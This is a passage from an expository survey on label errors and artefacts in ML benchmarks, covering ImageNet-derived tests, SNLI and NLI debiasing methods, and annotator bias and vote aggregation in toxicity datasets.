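Published tests have inherited the problem to different degrees. ImageNet-Hard consists of photographs that an image–text model misclassified in all of 324 zoomed crops. About half come from ImageNet, and for 32% of those, none of the answers the test accepts is correct. Guo rescored the photographs that contain an ImageNet category, accepting only categories that are present. The best model's accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, and no top-ten model moved by more than two places. Wrong labels lower a model's score when it answers correctly and raise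 it when it repeats the error, and here the two effects nearly cancelled out. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the share of wrong labels suggests. However, about half of the best model's errors under the original scoring were on photographs without a correct answer, so a claim that the remaining errors reveal a deep weakness in vision models is less trustworthy.

ImageNet-A is the exception. Its builders kept web photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified, but one annotator who labelled a sample for Guo without seeing any model's output found only 10% of the labels wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself. To find out why, Guo applied the same selection rule to ImageNet's own images. ImageNet-A uses only 200 of the 1,000 categories, and its models had to choose among those 200. With all 1,000 available, the rule selected 6.9% of the images, and 28% of those had wrong labels. With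 200, it selected only 2.3%, but the share of wrong labels was still 24%. Removing 800 possible answers prevents many model errors, about equally for photographs with right and wrong labels, so the rule selects fewer images without raising the share of wrong labels.

This does not account for the whole difference, because 24% is still well above the 6.5% of labels that were wrong in those 200 categories before selection. ImageNet-A's builders also had people pick out clear photographs of single objects at the end. Guo's rerun left out this step, which probably removed many of the remaining errors. The 10% is uncertain, since the annotator could not decide on 60 of the 200 photographs.

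As a remedy, Guo proposes selecting failures first and then checking the labels. From 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 models got wrong, Guo kept the 444 for which ReaL and ReImageNet both confirmed the label and found nothing else in the picture. Thirty-six models not used in the selection scored 22% on the larger set and 44% on the checked one. The checked images are still hard, but errors on wrong labels made up 48% of the total, and setting those aside leaves only about half of the failure implied by the raw score to be explained.

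### People and models labelling together

Checking labels at this scale now usually involves models as well as people. In an earlier case study, Volkov's group looked at difficult images for which the answers of GPT-4o, a multimodal model from OpenAI, differed from the labels of their trained annotators. The annotators accepted the model's answer or added it to their own in about half of the cases, and kept their original labels in the rest. The group concluded that people and models together do better than either alone, and for the second pass over ReImageNet they replaced the earlier suggestions with predictions from multimodal models.

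Guo tested how well two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, could find wrong labels alone, counting a label as wrong only if both models flagged it. On images that had survived a failure test, 86% of the labels they flagged were wrong, and they caught 68% of the errors that ReImageNet lists. On randomly chosen images, the figures fell to 68% and 47%. On ImageNet-A, they caught only one of the 14 errors that the human annotator had found. The annotator also accepted 29% of the wrong labels in a set of control images whose labels were already known to be right or wrong.

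Suggestions from a model help people notice objects they would have missed, but can also introduce the model's mistakes into the labels. Volkov and colleagues made the suggestions optional and removed the models' names from them, but acknowledge that the suggestions may still influence annotators. They are more worried about newer tests for multimodal models. Some of these tests take their labels from the same models they evaluate, so a high score may show only that a model's answers match labels it produced.

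## SNLI: clues left by the people who wrote the sentences

Workers wrote half of the data in the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI) themselves, knowing which label each sentence had to fit, whereas ImageNet's workers judged existing photographs. Most of SNLI's labels are right, but the wording often reveals them.

Natural language inference is a task in which a model takes one sentence, the premise, as true and decides whether a second, the hypothesis, must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral). Doing this well seems to require understanding both sentences. According to *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024), the task was a popular test of language understanding until large language models became dominant.

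### Three sentences for every caption

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, a dataset meant to be big enough to train neural networks. The best hand-labelled collections at the time had fewer than a thousand examples each. The premises came from Flickr30k, a set of photo captions that other crowd workers had written. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw a caption without its photograph and wrote three new ones: one that was definitely true of the photo (entailment), one that might be true (neutral), and one that was definitely false (contradiction). About 2,500 workers took part, and the dataset has 570,152 pairs, with the three labels almost equally common.

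"A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences describe the same event. SNLI solved this old problem by asking people to imagine a photograph, since two captions for one photo clearly describe the same event.

To check the labels, Bowman and colleagues gave about 57,000 of the pairs to four more workers each. The labels were good by the standards of crowd work. At least three of the five people involved agreed on 98% of the pairs, and the majority label matched the one the writer intended on 91%.

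The instructions included a sample answer of each type for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field." Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, later found the same habits throughout the dataset:

| Label | Sample answer in the instructions | Matching habit in SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are animals outdoors. | Replace specific words with general ones and drop the number |
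| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | Add a purpose, a cause or an adjective |
| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. | Describe an activity that rules out the one in the caption |

"Animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most strongly tied to entailment in SNLI, and Gururangan and colleagues think the sample answers primed workers to use them. This is plausible but hard to prove, because they didn't rerun the task with different samples. Some habits probably have other origins. Workers often wrote contradictions with "nobody" or "no", or said that the person in the caption was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" is also tied to contradiction, probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

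Length is another clue. Half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral, since adding a detail makes a sentence longer. Many workers seem to have written entailments by deleting words from the premise. Of the entailed hypotheses, 8.8% contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

### Guessing the label without the premise

Gururangan and colleagues measured how much these habits reveal about the labels by training a classifier on the hypotheses alone. They used fastText, a simple program that classifies a text by the words and word pairs it contains and mostly ignores their order. It predicted the right label for 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label.

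They repeated the test on MultiNLI, a later dataset whose premises come from ten kinds of text, including letters and fiction. Its workers also wrote three hypotheses for each premise, one for each label. The classifier scored 53.9% on the kinds of text it had trained on and 52.3% on others, while always guessing the most common label would score about 35%. The more varied premises seem to have weakened the clues without removing them.

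Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artefacts. An example that contains one can still be correct, as "Nobody is sleeping" does contradict "A person is sleeping". But "nobody" appears so rarely in sentences with other labels that a model can predict the label without using the premise. An ordinary held-out test won't reveal this, because the same workers wrote the test sentences.

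### Measuring a give-away word

To find out which words give the label away, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It compares how often a word w and a label c occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

$$\text{PMI}(w,c) = \log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)} = \log\frac{p(c \mid w)}{p(c)}$$

PMI is zero if the word carries no information about the label. With three equally common labels, it can't exceed log 3, or about 1.10.

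*Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) analysed a third of SNLI's training set and found 592 hypotheses containing "Nobody", 93% of which are contradictions. A third of all hypotheses are contradictions, so the PMI between "Nobody" and contradiction is log(0.93 / 0.333) = 1.03, close to the maximum.

Raw PMI overrates rare words. "Motion" appears in only 32 hypotheses, 97% of them entailments, yet it scores 1.07, higher than "Nobody". Gururangan and colleagues therefore add 100 to every word-class count before calculating PMI. For "Nobody", roughly 551 contradictions out of 592 become 651 out of 892, and the PMI falls to 0.78. For "motion", 31 entailments out of 32 become 131 out of 332, and the PMI falls to about 0.17.

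| Word | Label | Hypotheses with the word | Share with that label | PMI | PMI after adding 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sleeping | contradiction | 1,747 | 84% | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Nobody | contradiction | 592 | 93% | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| motion | entailment | 32 | 97% | 1.07 | 0.17 |

Even "sleeping" appears in only about 1.3% of these hypotheses. The 67% comes from a great many small clues, so banning a short list of words would not have fixed SNLI.

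### What the easy and hard scores show

A model that sees both sentences might not use the clues in the hypothesis. To find out, Gururangan and colleagues split the test pairs into "easy" ones, whose labels fastText had predicted correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" ones, whose labels it had got wrong. They then tested three strong models of the time on each part. The best, the Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN), scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap was larger on MultiNLI, where DIIN scored 87.6% on the easy pairs and 64.1% on the hard ones.

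"Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data" concluded that natural language inference models rely heavily on artefacts, and that most of their success comes from easy pairs. The second conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because easy pairs supply about 72% of DIIN's right answers on SNLI but also make up 67% of the test.

DIIN's score on the hard pairs is evidence that it uses the premise. A model that used only fastText's clues would get every hard pair wrong, since those are the pairs on which the clues fail, but DIIN got nearly three quarters right. It may have used clues in the hypothesis that fastText missed. Those clues can't account for much, though, because even BERT, a much stronger language model, gets only 72% of SNLI right from hypotheses alone.

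One would expect the 21-point gap if DIIN relied on clues when they were available. But the easy pairs may also involve simpler inferences, such as going from "dog" to "animal", which a model that uses both sentences should get right. The scores therefore show that SNLI accuracy overstates how well these models handle pairs without helpful clues, but not how often a model used a clue. Neha Srikanth and Rachel Rudinger made a similar objection in the title of a 2022 paper, which says that inference models "can ignore context, but they don't".

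### Editing a clue out

A more direct test is to remove the clue, keep the relation between the sentences the same, and see whether the model's answer changes. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates both this test and the search for clues. A language model reads batches of unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair of sentences. It proposed 625 patterns for MultiNLI, and 172 remained after duplicates and faulty code were removed. The program then kept only patterns that were associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a second part, and selected ten of these.

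For each pattern, GPT-4o then rewrote examples to remove it without changing the correct label, while a different language model checked the result. A human audit found that 94 of 100 accepted rewrites had kept their label. Ravuru and Srivastava counted a clue as used if removing it significantly lowered the model's probability for the associated label. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more thorough training. Five of the ten patterns show the range:

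| Clue | Points to | Share of that label's pairs with the clue | Average drop when removed (points) | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | entailment | 88.5% | 15.0 | yes | yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 9.1% | 11.1 | yes | yes |
| Negation in the hypothesis | contradiction | 31.6% | 7.9 | yes | yes |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 4.2% | 6.8 | yes | no |
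| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 1.0% | 7.4 | no | no |

BERT used nine of the ten clues and RoBERTa used six, with the same result in all three training runs. Three of the clues that BERT used made almost no difference to RoBERTa when they were removed, so two models can learn different shortcuts from the same data.

The pattern in the last row has the strongest association with its label of all ten, but its result did not reach significance. Ravuru and Srivastava present this as proof that models don't always exploit strong patterns in a dataset. The general point is right, but this is a poor example. The average drop of 7.4 points is nearly as large as the one for negation, and the pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to reach significance.

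Film reviews provide a better control. Words such as "worst" predict a negative review very well, but a rewrite that removes them and keeps the opinion has to express it another way. The program found ten such patterns in each of two review datasets. When it removed the ones common enough to test, BERT's answers hardly changed, as they should if the model responds to the opinion rather than to a particular word.

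*UNMASK* can find only clues that can be written as a line of code, which excludes style and topic. Its edits also often remove several clues at once, and rewriting a hypothesis to share fewer words with the premise changes much of the sentence. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat each measured drop as an upper limit on the effect of the clue being tested.

### HANS: when shared words mislead

The largest drop in that table is for word overlap, a clue that a hypothesis-only classifier can't use because it lies in the relation between the two sentences. HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test published in 2019 by Thomas McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen, checks whether models rely on this clue. It contains 30,000 generated pairs in which the hypothesis is made of words from the premise. The hypothesis follows from the premise in only half of the pairs, so a model that always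 answers "entailment" scores 50%.

The pairs target three rules of thumb, which *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) lists as lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent. Lexical overlap means treating any reuse of the premise's words as entailment, which fails when the premise is "The judge advised the scientist" and the hypothesis is "The scientist advised the judge". Under the subsequence rule, any unbroken run of words from the premise counts as entailed, so "The lawyer left" would follow from "The nurse near the lawyer left". Under the constituent rule, any complete phrase or clause from the premise counts as entailed, so "The lawyer left" would follow from "If the lawyer left, the nurse slept".

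In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, BERT trained on MultiNLI scored about 84% on the MultiNLI test and 52% on HANS. RoBERTa scored 74% on HANS after the same fine-tuning, which suggests that its broader pretraining on plain text had made it less dependent on word overlap. Low scores on HANS are hard to dismiss because the vocabulary is simple and people find the sentences easy. But HANS tests only a few sentence patterns, so a high score rules out only the rules of thumb it targets.

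### Filtering, balancing and rewriting the data

Gururangan and colleagues warn that trying to fix the dataset by deleting the easy examples and training on the rest can create new artefacts. Suppose 1,000 hypotheses contain "no", of which 800 are contradictions, 100 neutral and 100 entailments. A hypothesis-only classifier labels all of them contradictions, so the filter deletes the 800 that the classifier got right. The remaining 200 are all neutral or entailed, so "no" now reliably signals that the answer is not contradiction. Deleting easy examples also removes useful information, such as the fact that a dog is an animal.

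Gururangan and colleagues would rather balance the clues across the labels. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization*, did this by weighting each training example in inverse proportion to the probability of its label given the hypothesis alone. A "Nobody" sentence labelled contradiction, which has probability 0.93, gets a weight of about 1.1, while a rare one labelled entailment, which has probability 0.035, gets about 29. The total weight of "Nobody" sentences is then the same for all three labels. Because a small error in a tiny probability changes the weight a lot, they also add a smoothing term that keeps the largest weights down.

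DIIN's accuracy on SNLI fell from 87.0% to 78.9% with the balancing setting that best hid the label from a hypothesis-only model. Almost all of the loss was on easy pairs; accuracy on hard pairs rose from 73.8% to 75.4%. Zhang and colleagues also tested on SICK and JOCI, two datasets in which people judged sentence pairs they had not written, and accuracy rose by less than a point on each. Balancing helped a DIIN trained on MultiNLI more, raising its accuracy on JOCI from 41.2% to 48.6%, probably because MultiNLI's clues would have pointed it to the wrong labels there.

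Another approach is to write new examples by hand. In 2020, Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets, in which experts make small changes to a test example that usually change its correct label. For the hypothesis "The pets are sitting on a couch" from the instructions, an expert might change the premise from dogs running through a field to dogs sitting on a sofa, which turns a contradiction into an entailment. A model that ignores the premise must give both versions the same answer, so it can get at most one right. The drawback is that experts have to write the edits. Language models can now do this, but a checker sometimes accepts an edit that has altered the meaning, so the old label no longer fits.

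### Collecting what models get wrong

Dataset builders can also have people try to fool a model from the start. For Adversarial NLI (ANLI), published by Yixin Nie and colleagues in 2020, writers tried over three rounds to produce hypotheses that a current model would misjudge. Starting a contradiction with "Nobody" will rarely fool the model, so writers gain little from the familiar clues. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, BERT models trained on MultiNLI scored 23% to 30% on ANLI, below the 33% expected from random guessing, even after training meant to reduce their use of clues. Scores below chance make sense if the writers kept examples that had fooled similar models, but they also mean that ANLI exaggerates how weak those models are on ordinary sentences.

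In *SEA-NLI*, Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) built an inference test about Southeast Asian culture. One of its questions depends on knowing that a Golden Pillow is a Thai variety of durian. GPT-5.2 wrote the sentences under rules meant to prevent known artefacts: hypotheses for the same premise could differ in length by at most four words, contradictions could not just add "not", and neutral sentences could not use "might". The researchers then discarded every pair that either a simple word-based classifier or DeBERTa, a strong inference model, labelled correctly.

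Only 492 of 23,712 pairs (2.07%) remained after the first round. The other 98% did not necessarily contain artefacts, because DeBERTa takes both sentences as input and may have classified many of those pairs by sound inference. As with ImageNet's filtered tests, keeping the pairs a model gets wrong can also concentrate wrong labels, so human checking is essential. Annotators from the eight countries covered reviewed the pairs and changed 8.9% of the labels.

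### Training against a biased model

Product-of-experts training leaves the data alone and changes the loss. Christopher Clark, Mark Yatskar and Luke Zettlemoyer applied it to dataset biases in 2019. A designer first trains a biased model that can see only the clues, for example only the hypothesis. The main model then trains together with it. For each label c, the training procedure multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

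$$p(c) \propto p_{\text{main}}(c)\; p_{\text{bias}}(c)$$

The cross-entropy loss applies to this product, and only the main model's parameters change. At test time the designer discards the biased model.

Suppose the hypothesis contains "Nobody", and the biased model gives contradiction a probability of 0.93 and the other labels 0.035 each. The main model starts with one third for each label, so the normalised product is 0.93 for contradiction. If the label is contradiction, the error p − y that drives the update is −0.07. Without the biased model it would be −0.67, so the main model learns about a tenth as much from this example. If the label is entailment, the error for that label grows from −0.67 to −0.97, so the main model learns most from examples where the clue suggests the wrong label.

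In 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava built their biased model from the clues that *UNMASK* had found. Product-of-experts training raised BERT's score on HANS from 52% to 64%, and a variant that also balances the clues across labels raised it to 65%. The MultiNLI score fell by at most 1.2 points. RoBERTa's HANS score rose from 74% to 78%. BERT's improvement is real, but it varied by about four points between training runs, and BERT still got over a third of HANS examples wrong, though each has only two possible answers.

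Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, reports that agreement with a hypothesis-only model on SNLI fell from 49.85% to 45%, while accuracy fell only from 89.3% to 89.1%. This is weaker evidence. Despite the paper's title, the method gives less weight to examples on which the hypothesis-only model is confident, whether or not it is right, rather than multiplying probabilities. The paper also gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in others. Only 45.8% fits the other results, since two models that are right 89.1% and 57.7% of the time must agree on at least 46.8% of examples, more than the 45% reported. But 45.8% is far below the 67% that fastText reached in 2018, so the hypothesis-only model had missed most of SNLI's clues and could do little to help the main model avoid them.

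All of these repairs depend on a person or program identifying the clues, and fixing only some of them can backfire. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) analyses a simple linear model that adds up its evidence. Suppose the meaning of a pair counts for 2, negation for 1 and word overlap for 2.5. On a pair where only overlap points to the wrong label, the total is 2 + 1 − 2.5 = 0.5, and the model is right. If a designer removes the model's reliance on negation, the total becomes 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, and the model is wrong, because negation had been helping to offset overlap. Alavi proves that in this linear model accuracy on the worst-affected group never falls as designers correct for more clues, though accuracy on other groups can. The paper's experiments used images, but the arithmetic would be the same for sentences.

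### When language models write the sentences

Hiring 2,500 people to write sentences is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models to write training data. Proebsting and Poliak gave SNLI's original instructions, with a small change to the output format, to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral, and had each model write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training captions. They then trained BERT to guess the label from the hypothesis alone. BERT was right 72% of the time on SNLI and 86% to 96% of the time on the hypotheses the language models wrote.

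The difference comes from repetition, not wrong labels. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's. But the phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in the training sentences GPT-4 wrote, which include only about 44,500 contradictions. Mistral's most repeated phrase was "sitting on a bench". A simple classifier using just ten words scored above 60% on each of the three generated datasets, but barely beat always guessing the most common label on SNLI.

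A likely reason is that SNLI mixes the writing habits of thousands of people, while each generated dataset reflects those of one model. Bowman and colleagues also told their workers not to reuse a sentence for many captions, but a language model that handles each caption separately can't follow that instruction because it has no record of what it wrote before. The results also support the idea that sample answers prime the writer. "Someone" and "catch", two of the words that help identify Llama's neutral sentences, both appear in the neutral example in its prompt.

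The clues also carry over from human writers to language models. A BERT classifier trained only on SNLI's human-written hypotheses correctly guessed the labels of 88% of the hypotheses GPT-4 wrote, a higher share than on SNLI itself. Training a model on one dataset and testing it on the other would therefore miss much of the problem. Proebsting and Poliak used models from 2023 and deliberately left their output unfiltered, so a careful team with a newer model should do better.

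### Larger models on the same tests

Madaan and colleagues tested six Llama 3.1 and Mistral models on five inference datasets, including SNLI, MultiNLI, HANS and ANLI. With no examples in the prompt, the models did poorly on nearly all of them. With a few examples, the largest reached 80% to 90% on some datasets but never passed 70% on ANLI. The researchers also read 40 of the largest Llama model's errors on MultiNLI. All 40 involved sentence pairs that people could reasonably interpret in more than one way, so the remaining errors reflect the labels as much as the model.

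Fine-tuning can make models rely on word overlap again. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), a Llama model and a Qwen model trained on a small part of MultiNLI got only 39.2% and 45.1% of HANS's non-entailment pairs right. Adding a written description of the task's principles to the training raised these scores to 47.5% and 50.3%, roughly the level of chance.

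*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) asks why language models still do well on MultiNLI after every noun is deleted from the sentences. A model that scored 90% on complete sentences and 60% without nouns would keep 27 of its 57 points above the 33% expected from random guessing, or 47%. Every system that answered directly kept between 36% and 72% of its advantage over guessing on MultiNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI.

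The models might have memorised MultiNLI's public test, or the remaining words might still contain clues. To test which, the researchers wrote 368 items that no model could have seen. All eight language models tested kept more of their performance on items in MultiNLI's style than on items written without clues. This advantage disappeared when the researchers also removed function words, small grammatical words such as "not" and "some". Memorisation can't explain a difference on new items, so clues are the better explanation.

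Still, a model that relies on clues when the nouns are missing may not need those clues when it has the whole sentence. The models that the researchers accessed as online services showed no special advantage on MultiNLI items that a hypothesis-only classifier can solve, and word overlap may guide them instead. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) had found that examples in the prompt were not enough to stop language models from using shortcuts, and suggested having them reason step by step. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* leaves open whether reasoning models in general avoid the problem.

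## Toxic comments: labels that depend on who gives them

Whether a comment is offensive depends on the reader as well as the words, so two careful annotators can give it opposite labels. No expert can settle the disagreement the way a wildlife biologist could settle which snake was in an ImageNet photograph. A classifier trained on these labels learns the judgments of whichever annotators the dataset's builders happened to hire.

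Researchers use "toxicity" loosely for rude, abusive or hateful language. Hate speech is narrower and targets people for characteristics such as race or religion.

### From votes to a moderation score

Researchers usually get the labels by asking several workers to judge each comment. In 2017, Thomas Davidson and colleagues searched Twitter for terms from HateBase, an online list of hate-speech vocabulary, and had at least three crowd workers label each of about 25,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive or neither. In 2018, Antigoni Founta and colleagues had five workers label each of about 100,000 tweets as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. Researchers then train a classifier on one label per tweet, normally the majority's.

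The most widely used toxicity classifier is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. A website sends it a comment and gets back a score between 0 and 1. The site's owners decide what happens to comments that score above a chosen threshold. They might hold a comment for a human moderator, as a tool at the New York Times does, or warn the writer before it appears. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026).

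Jigsaw scaled the scores on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, so they overstate the probability that a comment is toxic on a forum where few are. Hartmann and colleagues also found that Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion, but let its annotators apply the label if either condition held. A rude joke unlikely to drive anyone away could therefore be labelled toxic.

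### Dialect and the "offensive" label

African American English (AAE) is a group of dialects spoken by many Black Americans and some other people. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) compared sentences that mean the same thing in AAE and in general American English. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and its AAE equivalent, "I saw his ass yesterday", a score of 95%.

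To look for the source of such scores, they estimated the dialect of every tweet in the Davidson and Founta datasets from its vocabulary. The estimated probability of AAE correlated at 0.42 with the "offensive" label in the first dataset and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the second. Most of the correlations changed very little when they left out the tweets containing any one word, so hardly any of the effect came from single words. The exception was the "hateful" label in the Founta data, where the correlation fell from 0.14 to 0.05 when they left out tweets containing one slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed.

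These correlations don't prove that the annotators were wrong. Davidson's team collected tweets by searching for HateBase terms, which picks up AAE tweets that use those words harmlessly along with abusive tweets, so the collection method may have created some of the link. Estimating dialect from text is also contested, as the survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) points out.

Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each dataset and measured its false-positive rate, the share of tweets without a given label that the classifier gave that label anyway. They compared AAE with what they call White-aligned English:

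| Training data | Label | False positives, AAE | False positives, White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Founta | abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

Overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because the Davidson classifier was right on 94.3% of AAE tweets, compared with 87.5% of White-aligned ones. With so few errors, the false-positive rate could be 46.3% only if annotators had given at most about 12% of the AAE tweets a label other than "offensive". A classifier can score well on such data by labelling nearly everything in the dialect offensive. The 46.3% is also probably too low, because a harmless AAE tweet that the classifier labelled offensive counts as correct if the annotators had labelled it offensive too.

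The pattern held outside the two datasets. On tweets from people who had stated their own race, the Davidson classifier gave "offensive" an average probability of 20.0% for Black authors and 13.5% for white authors. This comparison doesn't require guessing anyone's dialect, but it assumes that the two groups' tweets are equally offensive on average. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises another 2019 study, in which Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets. All five predicted abuse more often in AAE tweets.

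### Telling annotators about the dialect

Did the annotators understand what they were reading? To find out, Sap and colleagues had new crowd workers rate 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each of three conditions. A control group saw only the text. A second group also saw the tweet's estimated dialect, and a third saw a note that the author was likely to be Black, where the dialect suggested it. These are the shares of "yes" answers for AAE tweets:

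| What annotators saw | Offensive to you? | Could offend anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Text and likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Text and author's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

Both kinds of information significantly lowered ratings of whether a tweet could offend anyone, but only the note about race significantly lowered ratings of personal offence.

The tweets were the same throughout, so the difference must come from what the annotators were told. As well as the dialect, they were given instructions explaining that certain words are harmless in AAE, and the worked examples for the race condition marked tweets with those words as not toxic. Some annotators may have followed these hints, and others may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment is good evidence that guidelines can change the labels, but weaker evidence that knowing the dialect is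 enough to change them.

In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) kept the existing labels but trained a classifier to detect toxicity while suppressing features that reveal African American English (AAE). They report far fewer false positives on AAE text and almost no loss in hate-speech detection.

### What annotators believe

Ratings also vary with annotators' opinions, more for some posts than for others. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues had 641 Americans rate the same 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English (AAE) and five contained swearing.

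Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57). Conservatives also gave lower ratings (−0.44), and people who thought hate speech does serious harm gave higher ones (0.53).

The paper's abstract also reports that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic. This is true, but the effect is tiny. The correlation between racist beliefs and ratings of how racist the AAE posts were was 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation, compared with about a third for the anti-Black posts. No belief was significantly linked to ratings of how offensive the AAE posts were. But in a second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, conservatives rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist.

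In both studies, white and Black annotators rated AAE posts similarly. Hiring more Black annotators may therefore do little about the dialect problem unless the guidelines also change.

### Three votes to two

Suppose five annotators read "Where is white history month?", from one of the anti-Black posts in that study, and three call it toxic. A majority vote records "toxic" and discards the two dissenting votes, along with who cast them.

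The result also depends on the pool of annotators. Suppose people who think hate speech does serious harm would call this comment toxic 70% of the time, and everyone else 20% of the time. If 80% of the pool thinks hate speech does serious harm, a random annotator says "toxic" with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60. By majority vote, 68% of five-person panels will then label the comment toxic, and the other 32% will label it non-toxic. If the pool is split evenly, the probability falls to 0.45, and only 41% of panels will label it toxic. The more likely label changes from toxic to non-toxic, though the comment and the guidelines are the same.

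Close votes are common. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) reports that in a set of 107,620 social media comments with five ratings each, two annotators of the same comment disagreed about whether it was toxic 35.9% of the time.

### One correct label: the Dawid–Skene model

One response is to assume that the comment has a correct label and that some of the five annotators got it wrong, and then work out whom to trust. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic method for this in 1979, to handle cases where doctors had assessed the same patients differently. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) uses the term latent-truth models for methods that treat the true label as a hidden quantity to estimate.

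The Dawid–Skene model gives each annotator their own error rates. For toxic and harmless comments, it works like this:

1. For each comment, take the share of "toxic" votes as a first estimate of the probability that it is toxic.
2. Treating these probabilities as provisional truth, estimate two rates for each annotator: how often they say "toxic" when a comment is toxic, and how often they say it when a comment is harmless. Also estimate π, the overall share of toxic comments.
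3. Use these rates and Bayes' theorem to recalculate the probability for each comment.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

If v_j is annotator j's vote, step 3 is

$$P(\text{toxic} \mid v) = \frac{\pi \prod_j P(v_j \mid \text{toxic})}{\pi \prod_j P(v_j \mid \text{toxic}) + (1-\pi)\prod_j P(v_j \mid \text{harmless})}$$

An annotator who clicks at random says "toxic" equally often for toxic and non-toxic comments, so their vote multiplies every term by the same number and cancels out. Votes from annotators with a good record count for more, so two reliable people can outvote three careless ones.

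However, the model has no correct labels to compare against, so it estimates an annotator's reliability only from their agreement with the others. Suppose five annotators label 300 comments. All five call 100 of them toxic and another 100 harmless. The last 100 are in AAE, and three annotators call them toxic while two who know the dialect call them harmless.

Each disputed comment is first given a 60% probability of being toxic. The expected number of toxic comments is therefore 160, of which the two dissenters appear to have missed 60, or 37.5%. The other three appear to have wrongly flagged 40 of the 140 harmless comments, or 28.6%. Step 3 compares 0.533 × 0.375² = 0.075 for "toxic" with 0.467 × 0.286³ = 0.011 for "harmless", so the probability that a disputed comment is toxic rises to 87%, and then to 99.6% in the second round.

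The model estimates that the two people who understood the comments miss half of all toxic ones. It treats annotators' errors as independent once the true label is fixed, which is wrong when several people share the same misunderstanding.

There are still good reasons to think a label can be correct. Some annotators click carelessly, and a platform with a detailed written policy can check whether a label follows it. The dialect experiment also fits this view fairly well, since an annotator who labels a phrase toxic without knowing it is harmless in AAE has made a factual mistake that better instructions can correct. It is harder to say what information would resolve a disagreement about whether "Where is white history month?" is racist.

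### Disagreement as information

The other position is that models can learn something useful from a split vote. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, cite several analyses that trace most disagreement to systematic causes such as ambiguity rather than to carelessness.

The simplest way to keep the split is to use a soft label, which records the share of votes instead of the majority label. For the three-to-two comment, y is 0.6 rather than 1, and the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model predicts 0.6, just as it was lowest at 0.7 for the ten identical emails with seven spam labels. If the model starts at 0.5, the error p − y is −0.1 instead of −0.5, so a divided comment moves the parameters much less than a unanimous one. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) lists other signals researchers have used in the same way,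 including annotators' stated confidence and their second-choice labels.

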